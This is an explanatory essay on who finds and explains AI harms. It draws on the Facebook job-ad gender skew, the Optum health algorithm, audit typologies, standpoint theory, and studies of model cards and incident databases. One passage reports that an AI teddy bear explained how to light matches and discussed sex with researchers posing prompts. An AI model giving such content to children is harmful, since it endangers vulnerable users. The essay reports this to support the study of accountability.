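# Who finds and explains AI harms: developers, affected communities, auditors and journalists

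## Who builds, who is affected and who investigates

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide which job advertisements people see, which patients get extra care and how a toy replies to a child. Some of those systems harm people by treating them unfairly, giving them dangerous advice or denying them something they were due. Several groups work to find these harms and trace their causes: the companies that build the systems, the people the systems affect, and investigators including academics, campaign groups, reporters and regulators. Each group has different evidence and different powers to act on it.

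Facebook's job advertisements show how separate these groups can be. In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, paid Facebook to run advertisements for real vacancies in six countries. It asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the country and favour people likely to click, according to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Facebook's software chose which adults saw them. Across the six countries, 90.9% of the mechanic ads went to men and 78.6% of the preschool-teacher ads went to women, the British outlet Ekklesia reported. A woman who would have applied for the mechanic's job had no way of knowing that she had missed the ad. Global Witness could measure the skew, but only Meta, Facebook's owner, could change the software.

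Women's rights groups took the results to equality bodies. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect sex discrimination, and in October 2025 France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It had argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

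### Developers, deployers and affected communities

A developer is the organisation or person that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use on people. Meta is both, but often they are different companies. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, would explain how to find and light matches and talk in depth about sex when researchers prompted it, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy sold the bear, but OpenAI built GPT-4o, the language model that generated its replies. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. The industry uses these terms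 more loosely. OpenAI's statement called FoloToy "this developer", meaning a customer that builds a product on OpenAI's model.

An affected community is the people a system acts on or whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of policing software. Its makers build for the police forces that buy and use it. The residents whose safety depends on the software are not customers, and they may want something different from it.

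An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, lists Global Witness's findings as incident 580. That single entry covers an unknown number of people who never saw an advertisement. Counting incidents therefore does not measure prevalence, which is how often a harm occurs among all uses of a system or all the people it affects.

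### Noticing, measuring, explaining, mitigating

Finding an AI harm involves at least four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Global Witness first noticed that something might be wrong in April 2019, while looking at Facebook's public Ad Library. Only 3% of the people who had viewed an advertisement for jobs at Facebook itself were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of Facebook's British users were. It had to run an experiment to measure who was shown job advertisements. In a British trial that preceded the six-country one, men made up 96% of the people shown an advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses.

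None of these figures explains the skew, which could have arisen because the software showed each job to people qualified for it and more men are qualified mechanics. Researchers at the University of Southern California tested that possibility, The Intercept (2021) reported, by running pairs of advertisements for jobs that required roughly the same skills. One job in each pair was at a company with a mostly male workforce, and the other was at a company with a mostly female workforce. Facebook still showed more men the jobs at the mostly male companies and more women the jobs at the others, a difference that qualifications could not explain.

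That rules out one explanation but doesn't establish another. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes the likely mechanism, in which the software learns from what users click and can form a skewed profile of a user that then reinforces itself. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants, told Anadolu Agency that Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that the software uses age, interests, location and gender (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). Meta can directly test how much weight gender carries and what would happen to the skew without it, but outsiders can only infer this.

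Efforts to mitigate a harm, meaning to remove or reduce it, can fail if they rest on a wrong explanation. Meta told Global Witness that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. The skew arose later, when the software chose who would see the advertisements, and a rule about advertisers' choices does not affect that step.

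In one American health care case, outside researchers found and explained the harm, and the developer helped them correct it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selects patients for additional help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. This was because the software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients, by about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The researchers could not have done the next step alone. The developer, Optum, confirmed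 the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients and worked with them on a replacement measure, which cut the bias by 86% by one metric, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports. Outsiders can therefore explain a cause, at least where they can compare a system's scores with what happened to people, but a patient whom the software passed over would have seen neither the bias nor its cause.

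### What counts as an audit

Much of the organised work on AI harms is called auditing. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account.

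"Independent" here means that the assessors are separate from the team that engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. They must assess a specific system, ideally one in real use, but a closely related one is sometimes acceptable. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio examined the open-source software underneath its product. The definition excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract or on a model their authors trained for the purpose.

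Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages:

1. **Harm discovery:** learning that a harm may exist, whom it strikes and what to measure. Reports from affected people are one source; an auditor's own digging is another.
2. **Standards identification:** choosing the expectations to hold the system to. These can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's.
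3. **Performance analysis:** the evaluation itself, by whatever method suits.
4. **Communication and advocacy:** getting the results to those who might act on them, such as the company, a regulator or the public.

Global Witness went through every stage of the scheme, from the oddity in the Ad Library, through equality law and the purchased advertisements, to the complaints. The scheme has no separate stage for establishing a cause or for repair, so a complete audit can leave both to others. Birhane and colleagues also found that academics concentrate on performance analysis and rarely study harm discovery, so the research literature covers how to measure a suspected harm much more than how anyone came to suspect it.

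### The contract

Who pays the auditor, and on what terms, affects what the auditor can examine and publish. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the audited organisation an "internal auditor", and anyone without one an "external auditor". Their "internal" category therefore includes outside firms that a company hires, such as the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. "Contracted assessor" is a clearer name for an evaluator from another organisation who works under an agreement with the developer or deployer. A first-party evaluation is a developer's test of its own system, and a third-party evaluation is one by anyone else, whether or not they are paid for it.

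That ambiguity has caused disputes. Raji and colleagues count a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit as "third party", whereas *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who work in the field, classes contractors as "second party". When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, promoted a study of its software as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

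In the same study, academics working under a contract with pymetrics examined its code and ran the system on deliberately biased data, which an external auditor would seldom be able to do. But a contract also gives the company control over the audit. HireVue, another screening company, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set its scope and put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement; critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. External auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like, but many have only black-box access, meaning that they can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. They also risk retaliation from the company, so some want a safe harbour, which is a promise in law or company policy not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under set rules.

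Journalists and regulators usually work without a contract too, but their means differ enough to list them separately.

| Group | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, records of use; much less of what happens to people afterwards | Its own staff; its customers, through terms of use | The system, and who may use it |
| Contracted assessor | Whatever the agreement opens, sometimes before release | Only what the agreement promises | Nothing directly; it advises the client |
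| External auditor | Outputs, public records, interviews, data from volunteers | Nothing directly; it can complain or sue | Public and expert opinion |
| Journalist | Tips, documents, scraped pages, data from volunteers | Little, apart from public-records requests to government | Public attention |
| Regulator | Company records and staff, where the law allows | Answers, and in some cases penalties | The rules under which a system may run |
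| Affected person | Their own case; rarely the system's part in it, or how others fared | Little alone; a complaint can start an inquiry | Their own use, if they have a choice |

Regulators differ in their powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary guidance. Affected people can do more together than alone, for example through a user-driven audit, an investigation that ordinary users begin and carry out together, often in public on social media. Users have also prompted companies to allow outside scrutiny. After some noticed bias in how Twitter's software cropped photographs, Twitter released the code in 2021 and offered prizes for demonstrating harm.

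The law can also shift the burden of explanation to the company, which holds the inside evidence, when an outside measurement suggests discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm in the Dutch case, the Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it. The Institute added that Meta had a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping. Global Witness had also recorded differences by age, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

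### Where auditing came from

AI auditing takes its name and some of its methods from tests for racial discrimination in the United States. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these tests to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers worked together to document discrimination that no civil rights statute yet prohibited. Residents often did the research themselves, so the investigators and the affected community were largely the same people. A 1951 manual on "community self-surveys" argued that people trust knowledge more when they have gathered it on their own.

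By the 1970s the method had become an enforcement tool. The federal housing department sponsored large field tests in which people posed as home seekers. Researchers matched Black and white testers on age, appearance and whatever else they could control, so that a difference in treatment pointed to race. The matching was never perfect, and the tests were expensive. Researchers increasingly turned to correspondence studies, which replace the testers with invented applicants on paper. In the best known, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements and found that employers called back markedly fewer of the Black applicants. Some audits of online platforms automate this approach with programs that pose as users.

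Vecchione and colleagues see a loss as well as a gain in this history, because a few researchers could now run a rigorous study without any community taking part. The studies also measured only a small part of a longer process. Of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Tests of advertising software have a similar limit, since they record who sees a vacancy but not who applies or gets hired.

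Present-day evidence on AI harms is more varied. It includes theoretical arguments, comparisons of company reports with incident records, experiments with affected people, outside tests of commercial systems, journalists' investigations, first-hand reports from users, workers and families, and data from inside the companies. For each kind, the question is what it can show about who understands a harm.

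## Arguments about who is best placed to understand a harm

One argument for letting affected communities investigate AI harms is that they hold evidence that developers and outside experts lack. A stronger claim is that they understand the harm better than anyone else does. Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues make this stronger claim in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023). These queer researchers (they use "queer" for all LGBTQIA+ people) held a workshop on bias bounties, contests in which a company invites the public to find bias in its systems, as Twitter did in 2021. They conclude that "harmed communities understand their issues best" and are therefore best placed to audit the systems that affect them.

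If only the weak claim is true, a developer could collect evidence from affected people and do the rest of the work itself, but if the strong claim is true, the community should run the audit.

### Standpoint theory

The philosophical argument for both claims is older than the AI industry. Standpoint theory holds that people's position in society affects what they can know, and that people at the bottom of a hierarchy can sometimes see things about it that people at the top cannot. Its roots lie in Hegel's account of master and slave and in Marxist writing about workers, and feminist thinkers adapted it in the 1970s. The philosopher Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

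1. What people do every day shapes and limits what they can understand. The sociologist Dorothy Smith's example is housework and care. Men whom women relieved of this work could come to see it as part of nature and not as labour at all.
2. Research methods catch a bias that some researchers have and others lack, because it shows up when someone with different values repeats the experiment. They do not catch an assumption that every researcher shares.
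3. People whom a shared assumption disadvantages keep running into its effects, so their lives raise questions that nobody else has reason to ask.
4. Research that starts from those questions will therefore be less partial and less distorted than research that does not.

Harding's argument about biology and the social sciences also applies to software. Suppose a website records each user's gender once, at sign-up, and everyone on the development team thinks of gender as fixed. The team could test whether the software reads the field correctly and find nothing wrong, but a user who later changes gender would notice the fault immediately. Teams at Dennler and colleagues' workshop raised this problem, and one added that changing a name or pronoun can take time and money.

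Harding's conclusion is more modest than the strong claim. She writes that marginalised lives supply "the research agendas—not the solutions", and that the answers may lie with the people at the centre who make the policies. She also thinks that people who are not oppressed can do the research, since Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. By this reasoning, a user's complaint about an AI harm may start an inquiry whose answer is in the company's code. Her argument is therefore mostly about harm discovery, the stage of an audit that academics seldom study.

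Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, objects to the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from no place in particular. She argues that all knowledge is situated, meaning that someone obtained it from some position and with some instrument. A company's usage statistics are situated too, since they contain only what the company chose to record. Haraway sees good reason to trust the view from below, because people there are more likely to notice the god trick. But she warns against romanticising it, because seeing from below takes skill that belonging to a group does not confer.

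Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, reports that everyone in the debate now rejects the idea that marginalised people automatically know more. Whether they have an advantage depends on the question. Her example is the heroine of Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*, a domestic worker who learns a great deal because her employers talk in front of her as if she were not there. Blanche is good at reading their characters because her living depends on it. She checks what she learns with other people who know the town's white families, and she has no stake in her employers' version of events. Users of an AI system could have all of these advantages, but suffering a harm does not by itself provide any of them. An isolated user, for example, would have nobody to check their observations with.

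### Testing both claims on content moderation

Content moderation, in which software flags or removes social media posts, is a useful test because two groups of queer researchers have examined it. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent workshop than Dennler and colleagues'.

Evidence from the two workshops supports the weak claim. Teams at the earlier workshop knew that harassers disguise hate speech in ways that filters miss, and that some small hate groups use slurs the filters don't detect. They also knew that users write "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bian" for "lesbian" to keep their posts from disappearing. Participants in the newer workshop observed that some creators censor themselves because they expect the software to remove their work. A developer would struggle to learn this from its own records, which don't include posts that were never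 written.

The strong claim is less well supported. Affected users can say what they lose when a post is removed, which may be their income or the only place where they can meet people like themselves. But the participants said they could not tell why the software removed a post. Pranav and colleagues point out that when a company does not publish its criteria, users cannot know whether its definition of "sexually explicit" reflects broad community standards or the biases of a few decision-makers. Users also cannot see how often the software removes similar posts by straight people, which they would need to know to measure discrimination.

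A defender of the strong claim could reply that "understanding their issues" means knowing what the harm is, how serious it is and what would put it right. The claim is much more plausible on this reading. One team at the earlier workshop remarked that the right answer is often to stop using a system rather than improve it, and a bounty does not allow for that answer. But this reading no longer supports the conclusion that communities are best placed to conduct the audit, because an audit also involves measurement, and repairing a system usually requires knowing what caused the harm.

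Neither workshop can settle who is best placed to understand a harm. Dennler and colleagues asked nine teams of about three to five people what they wanted from bounties, but did not test what they knew. Pranav and colleagues gave 16 people half an hour to analyse descriptions of types of system, and acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings. They did not compare those findings with a technical audit, so they cannot show that participants found anything one would miss.

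### Evidence that never arrives

Affected people may hold good evidence that nobody uses. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two unjust ways this can happen. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe a speaker less because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience or explain it to others because society has no shared concept for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed.

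Bias bounties come close to both kinds of injustice. Participants in Dennler and colleagues' workshop worried that a company might judge a harm's severity by the number of people it affects, which would make reports from queer users count for less. This resembles testimonial injustice but is not a clear case of it, because a company can discount a small group in this way without any prejudice against its members. Some of the organisers had also entered Twitter's bounty and found that its scoring rubric failed to capture common harms to queer people. This is a milder problem than the lack of shared concepts that Fricker describes, because queer people already had words for these harms, such as "misgendering", and the gap was in the rubric.

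If Fricker is right, a company's complaint records will understate some harms, especially those to the groups staff are least inclined to believe. A low number of complaints is then weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Why developers may not look

Another argument for outside investigation is that developers organise their work so that many harms fall outside everyone's job. This argument does not depend on affected people having special knowledge. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job, usually outside their own team.

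Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Engineers working on general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, did not consider bias his problem because he expected whoever used the demos to know about it. He placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company with defence clients worked closer to the users, but he too was glad to have programme managers between himself and the customers, and no one along the chain accepted responsibility.

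The same division of labour affects what people know. A student building software to detect cancer told Widder and Nafus that he did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, and so could not judge the limits of his data. A researcher who regularly talked to customers did not fill in his company's ethics assessment, because that task went to engineers.

One interview suggests that developers can see a harm when they do look. A client had asked an engineer's team for software to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report a worker on a break as doing nothing. Her team neglected the project until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to inspect the footage.

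These interviews are better evidence about what engineers feel responsible for than about what they could find out. They also apply least to the largest companies, which build and deploy their own systems, so they explain little about Facebook's job advertisements. They fit Kumma, the talking teddy bear, much better, since one company built the language model and another sold the toy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only from the way different suppliers' technologies interact. Such a risk may not appear until the system is in use, in which case the deployer or the people affected will encounter it first. Even within a single company, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), responsibility shared by several teams or levels of management can become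 so diluted that no one is answerable.

A company can also use its distance from a harm to deny responsibility for it. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that OpenAI disowned responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of the workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

### The argument from incentives

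A company that searches for harms pays for the search, and if it finds one, it may also have to pay for a repair and face a lawsuit. The benefit goes largely to the people who would otherwise have suffered, and they may not be its customers. A company that cares only about profit will therefore search less than those people would want. Two of the workshop teams made a version of this argument, adding that queer users are too small a group to affect revenue much.

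Raji and colleagues see a similar pattern in companies' internal audits, which they say address, at most, the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce legal liability. Internal auditors can also focus on whatever is easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on narrow questions of fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product works. Incentives also affect what companies do after a harm is found. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation, so in that case people inside the company had already understood the problem.

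Harms to other people can become costly to a company, which weakens the argument. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said that his employer had cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. Others thought that a reputation for responsible AI helped to win sales. These are engineers' impressions of why their employers acted, but they suggest a better version of the argument, which is that companies have little reason to look for harms that would probably never come to light, though they do have reason to look for those that would embarrass them or drive away customers.

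### The case for developers

Developers have advantages that people don't gain by experiencing a harm. They hold the training data and usage records, and they can change the system and see what happens. This helps them establish a cause, because they can alter one thing while keeping everything else the same, as Meta could do with gender in its advertising software. Usage records can also help show how common a harm is, because they include people who never complained.

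Some people don't complain about a harm because they never notice it, like the women who were not shown Facebook's mechanic ads and the Black patients whom Optum's software passed over. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, since such harms become visible only when someone compares many people. But it does not prove that developers understand them best, because outside investigators made the comparison in both cases.

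People who feel a harm keenly may still not know its cause. Wylie takes this point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who argues that oppressed people know the daily workings of their oppression in detail but may lack the education or information to explain its origins. Wylie gives the example of workers in Mexico's export factories, who know exactly how managers extract more work from them but may not know about the movements of international capital that brought the factories to their towns. She also notes that inquiry often involves a trade-off between detailed knowledge of one setting and conclusions that hold across many. Affected people tend to know their own setting in detail, while a developer's records cover more settings.

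When people cannot see how an algorithm works, they make up explanations, which Motahhare Eslami and other researchers who study how people use computers call folk theories. For example, people write "seggs" on the theory that the software penalises the word "sex". A user whose post stays up may take this as proof, although the post might have stayed up with the usual spelling too. The theory could be right, but the user has no good way to find out, and others may copy the spelling regardless. Even when a creator's explanation for a post's disappearance is wrong, the creator may still be right that the post disappeared.

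Members of a community also disagree with each other. One team at Dennler and colleagues' workshop noted that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to familiar gender categories, while others find those categories oppressive. In Pranav and colleagues' workshop, participants listed many dangers of therapy chatbots for queer youth, but accepted that a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist. A developer who asks what "the community" wants may therefore get an answer that suits only some of its members.

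The answer will also depend on who is present. The philosopher Táíwò observes in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that people usually get into influential rooms because of earlier advantages, so routinely deferring to the marginalised people who are there can work against the rest of their group. Both workshops took place at AI conferences, and the organisers of both acknowledge that their participants were not typical. Standpoint theorists can accept all this, since Haraway denies that there is a single feminist standpoint and Harding wants research to start from many lives, including ones that conflict. Their position rules out treating one panel or spokesperson as the voice of everyone affected.

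### What each argument predicts

Most of these arguments are compatible, and each could hold for some harms but not others, but they lead to different predictions.

| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people hold evidence that others lack (weak claim) | Shown the same system, they report real harms that specialists miss | Specialists find the same harms in the same time |
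| Affected people understand the harm best (strong claim) | Their explanations hold up against company data, and their remedies work better than the developer's | Company data regularly contradict their explanations |
| Epistemic injustice | Companies act less often on accurate reports from groups they tend to disbelieve, or have no category for them | Companies follow up equally accurate reports at equal rates |
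| Divided responsibility | Harms go unnoticed most often where several companies' components meet | Companies that build and deploy their own systems miss just as many |
| Weak incentives | Developers report harms to customers more fully than harms to other people, and act mainly after publicity | Developers often disclose costly harms that nobody else would have found |
| Developers' advantage | Inside data reveal harms that no outsider reported, and correct outsiders' accounts of the causes | Outsiders' accounts usually survive a check against inside data |

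Divided responsibility and weak incentives would both lead developers to overlook harms to people who are not their customers, so it is hard to tell which is the cause. The most informative cases are harms to paying customers that arise only when two suppliers' products are used together. The suppliers have a strong incentive to find these harms, so if they still miss them, divided responsibility is the more likely explanation.

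## What developers report compared with the harms on record

If developers look mainly for harms that could drive away customers, their published reports should contain little about harms to anyone else. Several research teams have checked this by scoring the reports, or by comparing them with the risks experts foresee and the incidents journalists cover. These records contain only what somebody chose to write down, so a gap may mean that nobody looked for a harm, or that somebody found it and chose not to publish it.

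### Scoring the release reports

Companies often release an AI model with a model card or system card, a document that describes how the model did in tests. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 sets of these release reports and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. Sixteen volunteers scored the sources on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

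A source scored 0 on a subject if it didn't mention the subject, and 1 if it mentioned it only vaguely, such as by stating that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method. A score of 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The reports companies published at release averaged only 0.56. Developers' later studies of their own models tend to be fuller, which seems to have raised the first-party average, but they can come too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI, for example, published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. Release reports also varied widely by developer. Google's averaged 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, while those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI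 company, scored zero on every subject.

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Bias reporting fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 in the next, so its decline is less certain. Some of these averages cover very few models (four in the third quarter of 2022), and they depend on which companies released models that quarter. Reuel and colleagues also found declines when comparing successive models from the same company, which avoids the second problem. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

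The working conditions of data labellers and moderators received the least attention. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned them, and the researchers found no third-party evaluation of them.

### How much of the gap is real

The scale measures detail, so a badly designed test can score 3 if the paper describes it fully. The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 therefore does not mean that outsiders run better tests. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and peer reviewers expect a full account of the method, which nobody demands of a release report.

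The way the researchers found their sources widened the gap further. They looked for third-party studies by searching for each subject, with terms such as "stereotype" and "toxic". If a paper was included because it evaluated bias, they didn't score it on the six subjects it didn't cover. They included release reports because a company had released a model, and scored each one on all seven subjects. As a result, zeros were common among release reports and nearly impossible among third-party studies.

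In the published counts, 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports are zeros, and without them the average would be about 1.7. More than half of the gap between release reports and third-party studies therefore comes from subjects that developers left out, and the rest comes from less detailed accounts of the subjects they covered.

Omitting a subject is a failing, but a fair comparison would count omissions by both developers and outside evaluators. The study's breakdown by developer comes close, because it scores outside coverage as zero on any subject where the researchers found no outside evaluation of the developer's models. By this measure, outside evaluations average 2.11 for Google and 1.66 for Anthropic, compared with 1.30 and 0.51 for the companies' own reports. For EuroLLM, a model from a European academic consortium, the developer's own report scored higher, at 0.71 against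 0.29 for outside evaluations. This method still favours outside evaluators, because it pools all their studies of a developer's models but averages the developer's own reports release by release. Outside evaluators seem to add a lot, but mostly for well-known models, and about half of their evaluations concern sensitive content.

Outsiders cannot make up for what developers leave unreported on some subjects, because only the developer has the facts. Third-party entries on financial cost averaged 1.0 for each of Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, while outside studies of the same companies' models averaged 2.7 or more on sensitive content. An outsider can send a model thousands of prompts and count the offensive replies, but this doesn't reveal who labelled the training data or what they earned. Estimating emissions also requires knowing where the computing took place, and one interviewee said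 that some computing providers will not even give a data centre's zip code.

The study also excludes evaluations that developers carried out with outside safety organisations, because those concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. It covers general-purpose models but not the products built on them, so it could not include a problem that arose only when a toymaker put a model into a teddy bear.

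### Why companies run evaluations

The interviews give some support to the argument from incentives. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they do not want to look bad. But interviewees described intensive testing for sensitive content. A university researcher explained that companies see toxic output as a threat to their reputation, and worry less that bias or unequal performance will damage it.

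Developers may also report less on some subjects because they are harder to assess. Interviewees said that most of the subjects lack good tests, and that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the others. This could explain the thin reporting on privacy and labour, but not the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown in 2022 that they could do it.

These accounts come from ten people whom the researchers found through their own contacts. Only five worked for companies; the others worked at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The interviewers showed them charts of the trends before asking for reasons, so their answers are informed guesses about a known result and do not independently confirm it.

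### Model cards, expert lists and recorded incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether developers write about the harms that actually happen, which scoring reports for detail does not show. They used model cards from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the site's template unchanged. Many others were copies, and only 2,672 cards had a risk section with unique wording.

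The researchers compared the risks in these cards with two other collections. One was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. It gathers risks from published frameworks, mostly by academics and companies, and sorts them by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The subject categories are seven broad domains divided into 24 narrower ones. Rao and colleagues used a version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The other collection, the AI Incident Database, held 869 incidents in January 2025.

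A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the model-card risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. When the researchers tested it on the repository itself, its labels matched the human labels 83% of the time. The table below shows the shares, with the two largest domains, "discrimination and toxicity" and "system safety, failures and limitations", combined in the first row.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
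|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults in the model itself, whereas more than a fifth of the recorded incidents involved someone misusing a system. One card for a video-generation model warned that it "outputs realistic faces". In one recorded incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The card's warning names the feature that makes such fraud possible but doesn't describe the harm that could result.

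Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. For researchers, the evidence on malicious use is weak, because the difference is only 17% against 22%. A more basic problem is that the columns count different things. A framework normally lists a type of risk once, however common it is, while the incident database counts each event, so the percentages would differ even if researchers had foreseen every harm in the database. The table also can't show whether researchers give too much attention to socioeconomic harm. Rao and colleagues think researchers are looking ahead to harms that develop slowly and seldom make the news. That is plausible, but the figures would be the same if researchers' fears were exaggerated.

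The 37,401 mentions of risk in the developers' column include copies, so a warning that one developer wrote and hundreds of others pasted into their cards counts hundreds of times. Many people on Hugging Face are individuals adapting someone else's model, and the sample leaves out what companies publish elsewhere or keep in internal records. The column therefore shows what developers wrote about risk on a model-sharing site in 2024, and is poor evidence of what a company such as OpenAI or Google knows about its own products now.

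### How a harm becomes a recorded incident

The incidents column is not a neutral measure of harm either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation, where incident reports have helped make flying safer. The database's material comes mainly from news and trade media. Members of the public submit published reports, and editors review them and group those about the same event under one incident number. The editors must first decide whether something is an AI incident, a question that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats as fundamental.

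A harm enters the database only after someone notices it and connects it to an AI system, and usually only after a journalist decides it is worth a story. The skew in Facebook's job advertisements is in the database because Global Witness paid for an experiment and publicised the results. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), acknowledges that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational.

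This process favours sudden, dramatic events that the English-language press covers, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Harms that build up slowly are easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces an event that anyone would report. All the study's records came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

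Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rising count can mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that reporters have become more interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, says that a single failure attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine, which would lower the count. The paper suggests that this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of extra publicity.

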